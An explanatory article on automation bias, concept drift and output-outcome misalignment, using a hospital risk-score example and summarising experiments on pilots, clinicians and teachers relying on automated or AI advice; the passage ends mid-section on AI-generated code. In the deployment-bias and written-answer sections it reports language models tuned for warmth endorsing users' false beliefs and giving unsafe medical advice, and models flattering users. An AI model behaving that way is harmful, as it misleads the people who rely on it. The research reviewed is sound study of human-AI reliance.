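# Automation bias, concept drift and output-outcome misalignment in deployed algorithmic systems

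## What do automation bias, concept drift and output-outcome misalignment mean?

Automation bias, concept drift and output-outcome misalignment are three ways an algorithmic system can do harm after passing its tests. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, so a rule that used to hold no longer does. Output-outcome misalignment is a gap between how well a system's outputs score on the measure used to judge them and the results of using them. These problems can affect systems ranging from hospital alarms and credit scores to chatbots and coding assistants. An ordinary accuracy test on stored data can miss all three because they depend heavily on the setting in which people use the system.

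### From input to outcome

Using a deployed algorithmic system involves four steps. The system receives an input, such as a patient's pulse, blood pressure and blood results. A model turns the input into an output, such as a score, an alert or text. Someone makes a decision after seeing the output. The outcome is what then happens to the patient, borrower or customer.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes most of this chain with two functions. The function f is the model, which maps an input x to an output. The function h takes the model, the input and any outside information z, and returns the actual decision d. On a hospital ward, z could be the patient's pallor or a relative's remark, and h represents the doctor who weighs that information against the model's score. This scheme stops at the decision. *Ground(less)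 Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds the remaining link, from decision to outcome, in a causal diagram. It also splits the outcome into Y*, which is what the decision-maker cares about, and Y, which is the recorded quantity that a model can learn from.

Drift belongs between input and output. A model keeps applying the rule it learned from old cases, and the rule can go stale because the world has changed, because a different mix of cases now arrives, or because someone has altered the software or the data feeding it. (Strictly, concept drift is only the change in how inputs relate to the outcome, and "drift" is the wider word.)

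Automation bias occurs between a system's output and a person's decision. It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Output-outcome misalignment is a mismatch between a system's output and the eventual outcome, and it can occur even when the decision between them is sound. A doctor may respond sensibly and promptly to a correct alert, and the patient may still be no better off. Outcome figures alone can't show why a system failed to help. If patients fare no better after a hospital installs a model, the alerts may have been wrong, staff may have ignored good ones, or the treatment may have had no effect.

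### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital runs a model that scores every patient's risk of deteriorating (suddenly becoming seriously more ill) and flags those whose score passes a cut-off. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. It therefore misses 20 patients who will deteriorate and flags 70 who will not.

| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
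|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it leaves unflagged, 830 of 900, or 92.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 150, or 53.3%, so nearly half of the alarms a nurse answers are false. The model's accuracy is 91% (910 of 1,000 patients), but accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never flagged anyone would reach 90%.

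Unflagged patients are at lower risk, but 20 of the 850 (2.4%) will still deteriorate. If staff cut back their usual rounds for this group, they will find some of those 20 late.

Two further measures describe the score behind the flag. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate, so that about 30 in 100 patients scored at 30% deteriorate. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the score ranks patients. In a random pair of one patient who will deteriorate and one who will not, it is the chance that the deteriorating patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 1,000 patients make 90,000 such pairs, so with an AUC of 0.90 the model would order about 81,000 of them correctly.

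A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Halving every score doesn't change the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. But patients who now score 15% still deteriorate 30% of the time, and the old cut-off would flag far fewer people.

All these figures describe the model before anyone acts on its flags. If a nurse responds to a flag and treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating, the flag looks like a false alarm in the record.

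### Systems with a correct answer and systems without one

The hospital's model is a supervised prediction system. It learned from past cases, each labelled with what happened, and it predicts that label for new cases. Anyone who wants to check it can wait to see which patients deteriorated, then fill in the table. The wait may be long, and the label may only be a stand-in for what the hospital cares about, but each patient's prediction can be compared with a label.

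A generative system produces open-ended content, such as text or code, in response to a request. Suppose the same hospital has a language model write the notes that the night shift hands to the day shift. Two good notes on one patient can differ in every sentence, and two experienced nurses can reasonably disagree about which is better. The hospital therefore can't wait for an outcome and then count each note as right or wrong. Some generated work can be checked, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests, but code that passes may still be hard to maintain or fail to do what the customer needed.

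Evaluators usually fall back on ratings, and often have another language model do the rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines problems with how these automated judges are validated. The usual method is to collect several human ratings of each item, merge them into a single "gold" label, and count how often the judge agrees with it. That works if each item has one correct rating, but many items do not. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture it comes from. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible must still choose one, and the merged label does not record that uncertainty.

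The proposed remedy is to let raters mark every answer they find reasonable. When five commercial language models judged the toxicity of online comments, the judge chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the proposed method. So for generative systems, measuring the output is itself uncertain, even before considering users or outcomes.

### Deployment context and deployment bias

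Even when a correct label exists, a test measures only f. The hospital's results also depend on h, which varies from place to place. The deployment context, which shapes h, consists of the users and their workload, the point in the workflow where the output appears, the population served, staff incentives, and the upstream systems that supply the data.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model and have the same test report for it. In one, an alert pages an experienced nurse who has no other duty that shift. In the other, it appears as a coloured icon in a record that a junior doctor opens twice a night. The second hospital's laboratory also uploads results four hours late, its patients are older than those in the test data, and its managers reward staff for closing alerts quickly.

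Workload alone can reduce the share of deteriorating patients a ward catches. Suppose a night shift reaches only 120 of the 150 flagged patients in time and cannot tell which flags are right. On average, it will reach 64 of the 80 who would deteriorate. The model's sensitivity is still 80%, but the ward, relying on the alerts, catches only 64% of the patients who would deteriorate.

Suresh and Guttag use the term deployment bias for a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. It often arises because developers build and evaluate a system "as if it were fully autonomous" when in practice people within an institution interpret its output. In their example from criminal justice, developers designed risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit a future crime, but some courts have used the scores to help decide how long a sentence should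 be. Good test results on predicting crime do not show that the scores are suitable for sentencing. Suresh and Guttag also cite a study of risk tools in Kentucky, which showed that evaluating the system in isolation had produced unrealistic ideas of its benefits.

Their 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, keeps the definition and calls the problem challenging to fix because complex institutions and human decision-makers usually determine h. A developer can make the model easier to interpret or improve the screen that displays its output, but someone else decides whether to hire another night nurse.

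General-purpose language models have the same problem more broadly, because their makers cannot list every use in advance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the difference between pre-deployment results and real-world performance the evaluation gap. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

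### Where the terms come from

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation psychology. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois and NASA's Ames Research Center used it for the way automated aids skew human judgment, and distinguished omission from commission errors. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) extends the idea to whole organisations, which can also favour a system's suggestion despite contradictory information.

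The term "concept drift" goes back to Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986), which uses weather forecasting to explain it. A low barometer reading sometimes means rain and sometimes does not, which is noise. Drift is a change in which signs predict rain. For months after a volcanic eruption, for example, previously reliable signs may become poor predictors and previously poor ones become useful. After a wrong forecast, a learner has to distinguish noise from drift. Schlimmer and Granger tested their program, STAGGER, on a concept whose definition they changed twice during learning. Its performance fell immediately after each change, because the old definition no longer fitted the new examples, and then it learned the new definition.

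Output-outcome misalignment has no single settled name, and the terms in use overlap but differ in meaning. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) uses "target misalignment" for cases where an algorithm predicts something other than what people intended, such as re-arrest instead of crime. Guerdan and colleagues (2023) took "target variable bias" from earlier work and used it to cover five sources of statistical bias in labels. They apply the term only to supervised prediction, not to generative models. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) calls a similar gap "target specification bias" and points out that representative data do not close it.

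Past decisions can also create this gap. If doctors have always treated a certain kind of patient early and well, those patients look low-risk in the records, and a model trained on them will give such patients low risk scores. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, call this "decision dependency". They asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk predictors, and checked whether the code estimated risk without the intervention or risk under past practice. When the prompt for the healthcare task gave no hint, none of the six earlier models dealt with the problem, and only 2% of responses from the five newer models did. In 40% of the newer models' responses, the problem was acknowledged in the prose but not adequately addressed in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption needed and the procedure, success across the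 study's settings rose to 99–100%.

"Outcome performativity" is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, define it with a function p*(x, ŷ), the probability of the outcome given a person's features x and the prediction ŷ made about them. A patient with certain readings might have a 60% chance of deteriorating if the system doesn't flag them and 35% if it does. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the definition is narrow, because the readings must stay the same and only the prediction about that patient may affect that patient's outcome. Car navigation does not straightforwardly qualify, since a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to other drivers. A crowded ward may not qualify either, if answering one alert delays the next. Kim and Perdomo present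 the term as their own, while *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) attributes it to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues.

Most of these terms came from work on predicting labels. They fit less well when a hospital ward's flags are right and the doctors heed them, but the hospital has no bed or treatment that would change the patient's outcome. They hardly fit a badly judged handover note at all.

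## Why do people follow a wrong score or alert?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to supervising automatic machinery. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, and then they ask a person to watch the machine in case it goes wrong. Laboratory studies had shown that even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators who rarely run the process by hand are also out of practice when they have to take over.

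A nurse with a risk score or a pilot with a warning display must still make the decision, but an aid has already produced an answer, and that answer is usually right.

### Omission and commission errors in the flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared people doing the same monitoring work with and without an aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events over eight trials. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events and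 a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups faced identical events, so general carelessness can't explain the gap. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. The commission figure has no comparison group because the other students had no aid to follow.

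Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid's correct prompts on 88 events helped them more than its failures on the other 12 hurt them, so an aid can be worth having even if it causes new errors.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had heard beforehand about five other signs they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

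The simulator errors probably came from not checking the gauges, rather than from seeing the contradicting evidence and dismissing it. Skitka tested this with a written scenario in which a computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show the other engine failing. Seventy students each made 18 choices, knowing every time how reliable each source was. With both readings in front of them, they showed no preference for the computer on average and mostly chose the more reliable source.

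Pilots may also follow a wrong alert because they expect other cues to confirm it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who expects signs of a fire might glance at a gauge without noticing that its reading is normal.

### Gains and losses on the ward

The hospital example shows how an aid can both help and harm the same ward. Suppose that 100 patients will deteriorate. Staff working without the model would catch 70 of them, and the model flags 80. Suppose also that staff respond to every flag, and that without the model they would catch 70% of the patients it flags and 70% of those it misses.

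If staff keep judging unflagged patients as carefully as before, they catch 70% of the 20 patients the model misses, which is 14, so the ward catches 80 + 14 = 94 in total. If they stop looking at unflagged patients, the ward catches only 80. In general, if staff catch a share q of the patients the model misses, the ward catches 80 + 20q.

A ward that stops checking unflagged patients still catches ten more patients than it did without the model. Working alone, staff would have caught 56 of the 80 flagged patients and 14 of the 20 unflagged ones. With the model, they catch all 80 flagged patients, a gain of 24, but miss the 14 unflagged patients they would have found themselves. A manager who compares 80 with the old figure of 70 will see an improvement and may never learn that 94 was possible. If a weaker model flagged only 60 of the 100, a ward that stopped checking the rest would catch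 fewer patients than a ward with no model.

The figure of 94 is probably too high, because the nurse and the model may both miss a patient whose blood pressure and pulse look normal. If staff could catch only 40% of the patients the model misses, the best total would be 88.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and when an aid is usually right, most checks seem unnecessary. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This can be a sensible use of limited time if the system's confident predictions are seldom wrong.

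Skitka's group proposed that people may also treat a computer as an authority, seeing it as smarter than themselves and deferring to it much as they would to a senior colleague. The simulator results support only a weak version of this idea. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated about 81% on average, so they followed it even though they underrated it. Still, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44).

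People may also follow an aid because they feel less responsible for the result. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat the aid as another member of the group. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. Adding a second person may not restore the lost effort. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were assigned to monitor the system, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind.

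There is little evidence that holding people accountable makes them less likely to follow a wrong score or alert. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but because this feeling was not randomly assigned, it may simply be more common among careful pilots.

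Workload should matter too, because a person busy with one task has less attention left for checking another, but the simulator study found no sign that students moved attention from the gauges to the joystick. The joystick task was continuous and demanded more attention than anything else on the screen, so such a shift should have improved tracking. The group with the aid paid less attention to the gauges, but they did not track the target better or find the work easier.

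Bainbridge's point about rare events applies especially to a good aid. On the example ward, one patient in ten deteriorates, but among patients the model doesn't flag, only about one in 43 does. If a nurse skips the check on ten unflagged patients, there is a 79% chance that none of them will deteriorate. Skipping the checks therefore does no harm on most shifts, and the nurse has little warning that it is a bad habit. A more accurate model would miss fewer patients, which would make it even harder to stay alert for them.

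### Experiments with clinicians

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard risk categories after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced in 46%.

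Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the model's answer, which should have exposed the fault. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

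In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a pathology study by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the output of a working AI model. A laboratory test on the tissue needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing wrong AI output, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7%. In another 29, correct AI output led an expert to fix a mistake.

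Average estimates moved closer to the truth with the AI, but at the 25% line, harmful switches outnumbered useful ones. Some of the 38 may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since experts vary a good deal in estimating tumour cells by eye. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how often people would have changed their answers anyway.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which gives some evidence on workload. The experts made the same number of harmful switches with and without the countdown, 19 of 280 in each condition. But their estimates after those switches were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 switches in each condition, that difference is suggestive at best. The experts also moved closer to the AI's figure when they were short of time.

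Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* whether doctors would abandon a wrong classification after seeing evidence against it. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The classification was wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

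They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the ineffective drug at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

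The physicians' own choices help explain why they did not learn from the evidence that the classification was wrong. In the first experiment, a physician who treated patients at the average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others. The classification would look right because the physician had acted on it. To find the error, physicians had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups, or leave more patients untreated and see how many recovered.

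It is less clear that AI contributed much to this pattern. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public, who were not told that the classification was AI-based. The physicians' general attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability also had no detectable effect on how often they treated each group. They may have followed the classification because it looked official, whether or not it came from AI.

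### When does following count as a bias?

Vinas and colleagues caution that following the AI may have been a reasonable policy that happened to fail, because the physicians in their study knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The same explanation could apply to any experiment that only counts how often people accept wrong advice. If an aid is right in 80% of the cases where it disagrees with its user, a user who can't tell when it is wrong should always defer, and will be wrong in the other 20%.

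To call reliance a bias, a researcher needs to know what people would have decided alone and how often the aid is right when it disagrees with them. The researcher also needs to know what other evidence people could have checked, and how hard it would have been to check. Following wrong advice is a bias if available evidence would have shown that the advice was wrong and was worth the effort of checking.

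Schemmer and colleagues (2023) define two measures that cover part of this. Both require people to record their own answer before they see the advice.

Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's own errors that they correct when the advice is right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{own answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{own answer wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of a person's own right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong:

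$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{own answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{own answer right, advice wrong}}$$

A low value on the first measure indicates under-reliance, and a low value on the second indicates over-reliance.

Suppose nurses on the example ward judge each patient before seeing whether the model has flagged them, and they disagree with the model on 100 patients. The model is right on 70 of these and the nurses are right on the other 30. The nurses switch to the model's answer for 49 of the 70, so their relative AI reliance is 70%. They keep their own answer for 12 of the 30, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. Their final answers are right for 49 + 12 = 61 of the 100 patients.

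These nurses' main weakness is telling good advice from bad. A nurse who switched at random, with the same probability p whatever the quality of the advice, would score p on the first measure and 1 − p on the second, for a total of 100%. These nurses total 110%, which is only slightly better. If they had always deferred to the model, they would have been right about 70 patients, with a relative self-reliance of zero, so keeping only 40% of their right answers is not as clear a sign of serious over-reliance as it looks. The policy that gives the most right answers may still not be the best, because missing a deteriorating patient is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit.

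The pathology study's 7% can't be converted into either measure because it is a share of all 560 assessments. Calculating relative self-reliance, for example, would require the number of times the expert was right and the AI's advice was wrong. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, the experts averaged 0.51. That looks fairly sensible, since Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that moving about halfway is generally rational when advice is well meant and independent, and that people typically move only about 30%. But the experts still moved their estimates toward the AI's figure when it was inaccurate, though less strongly.

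The simulator experiment is better evidence of bias. The students knew that the gauges were always right. They could check them on the same screen by glancing away from the joystick task, but they often didn't.

### When people resist advice, or choose which advice to follow

People also reject good advice from algorithms, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

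Nurses on a hospital ward see a model's false alarms more often than its misses. Of the example model's 150 flags, 70 are false alarms, and nurses will deal with some on every shift. They will seldom come across the 20 patients the model missed. They could easily become too sceptical of the flags while still trusting the absence of a flag too much.

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated the precision of their own information, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. So a person can undervalue advice when comparing it with their own view and still be too quick to skip forming a view. The pathology experts also resisted advice. They dropped their first answer and crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments.

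People can be more likely to follow advice that fits their prior beliefs, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call selective adherence. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, none of which showed that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible, but only one of the two experiments that tested for selective adherence found it.

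*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 1,339 Greek teachers in which the source of a recommendation mattered in only one direction. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

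When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague, a difference of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. When the mark was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference. This is evidence that teachers deferred more to AI, but only when the mark was too harsh. Much of the error was unrelated to AI, since teachers who thought the harsh mark came from a colleague were still about 1.4 points off on average, even with the checklist.

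Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to teachers seeing the strict AI as more competent. That explanation is shaky, because their descriptive results show that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both the harsh and the lenient case, and gave those ratings only after they had marked the work. On average, the teachers were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade, scoring −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

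## Do people rely differently on systems that write answers?

Most of the aids in the experiments above gave a category, a number or an instruction, which a person could accept or reject as a whole. Prose and code are harder to judge because they can be partly right.

Suppose the hospital's language model writes a handover note containing 20 statements about a patient. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the note has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. If the only error is a wrong drug dose, the 19 correct statements around it may make the dose look more believable.

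The wording of a written answer usually doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong. A nurse can use a calibrated risk score of 30% to judge how much to doubt a prediction, but a language model often states a wrong dose as confidently as a right one. It may also add reasons and references, which look like evidence even when they don't establish whether the answer is correct.

Written answers also take longer to check. A nurse can check a flag by taking the patient's pulse and blood pressure. To check a note, the nurse has to go back through the record, which is most of the work of writing one. Suppose a note takes ten minutes to write, seven of them spent reading the record. A nurse who checks everything in a generated note saves at most three minutes, and can save more only by skipping some of the checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants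 said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. These self-reports may not match what people do, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave careful answers on a questionnaire.

It is less certain that fluency itself makes people more compliant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In the nearest test, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with a language model to a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A". The conversations were substantially more persuasive. But in a conversation the model also gives reasons, replies to objections and sometimes flatters the user, so fluency may not explain the difference.

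### Trained physicians and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), later published in NEJM AI, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

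Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

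Those averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 23 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Some physicians may have dropped a correct diagnosis because of a planted error. Others might have missed the diagnosis anyway, and scored lower only because they lacked the good advice that the first group had. Physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it.

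### When a source seems to support the answer

A study can separate those two possibilities only if it records what people think before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer along with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. CORA's wrong answers were mistakes the model made itself rather than errors planted for the study.

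Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched in 110 of these, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. The two rates add up to about 129%, compared with 100% for someone who switches at random, so these physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

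Judged only by the number of right answers, the physicians still relied on CORA too little. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608, so they would have scored higher by always deferring to it.

But they relied on it too much in one kind of case. Both measures depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

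| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | 93 of 121 switched (76.9%) | 17 of 50 switched (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | 8 of 23 held firm (34.8%) | 23 of 25 held firm (92.0%) |

Resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8% when a source seemed to back it up.

Trusting such an answer was sensible. Among the disagreements in the table where a source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%), so deferring every time would have given the physicians 121 right answers instead of the 101 they managed. Their reliance on the wrong answers was therefore a bias only if they could have spotted the fault with reasonable effort. The passages were on the screen, and no passage can truly establish a wrong answer. But a passage can cover the right disease and the right drug and still lack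 the fact that decides the question, and noticing that gap may take the knowledge the physician was hoping to get from the system.

The fall from 92% to 34.8% is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a source generously because they already found the answer convincing. Some changes of mind may also have had nothing to do with bad advice, since the counts imply that six of the 23 right answers physicians abandoned matched CORA's.

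*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that physicians value citations. Three physicians compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools such as literature search. They preferred the version with tools in 265 of 315 cases, and in 119 of those the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines.

### Giving up "I don't know"

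A system's written answer can also affect whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

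In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. A replication found 44% and 3%. When the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, the figures were 35% and 1%. (These participants had no money at stake. When people earned or lost small sums for right and wrong answers, the gap between the groups was about as large.)

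People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right. In the unpaid conditions, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without AI, so some must have given up answers they would have got right alone. One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 29.6, close to their accuracy of 28%. Those with AI averaged 75.9 but were right 10% of the time.

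Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right has a reason to prefer its answer to "I don't know". Three newer models the researchers tried, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often got the same questions right, although all three failed on the hardest. The experiments show how readily people trust a system they haven't tested. They are weaker evidence that people ignore signs of error, since a made-up uniform colour gives few signs that it is wrong.

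Puzzles can test whether people scrutinize an AI's answers, because people can check those answers by thinking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. According to Gizmodo, participants who consulted the AI accepted its answers 93% of the time when they were right and 80% when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

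People can learn to distrust a bad system if someone tells them when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. With feedback after every question, people trusted the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Participants seem to have been unable to tell from the conversations alone which model they had. A nurse reading handover notes is closer to the no-feedback condition, since people who believe a mistake in a note rarely find out about it.

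### Code and the steps of AI agents

Developers can check code by running it, which isn't possible with prose. But a run reveals only the faults it triggers, and developers have to read the code to find the others. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) points out that reading takes time and mental effort, which gives developers a reason to evaluate generated code less carefully.

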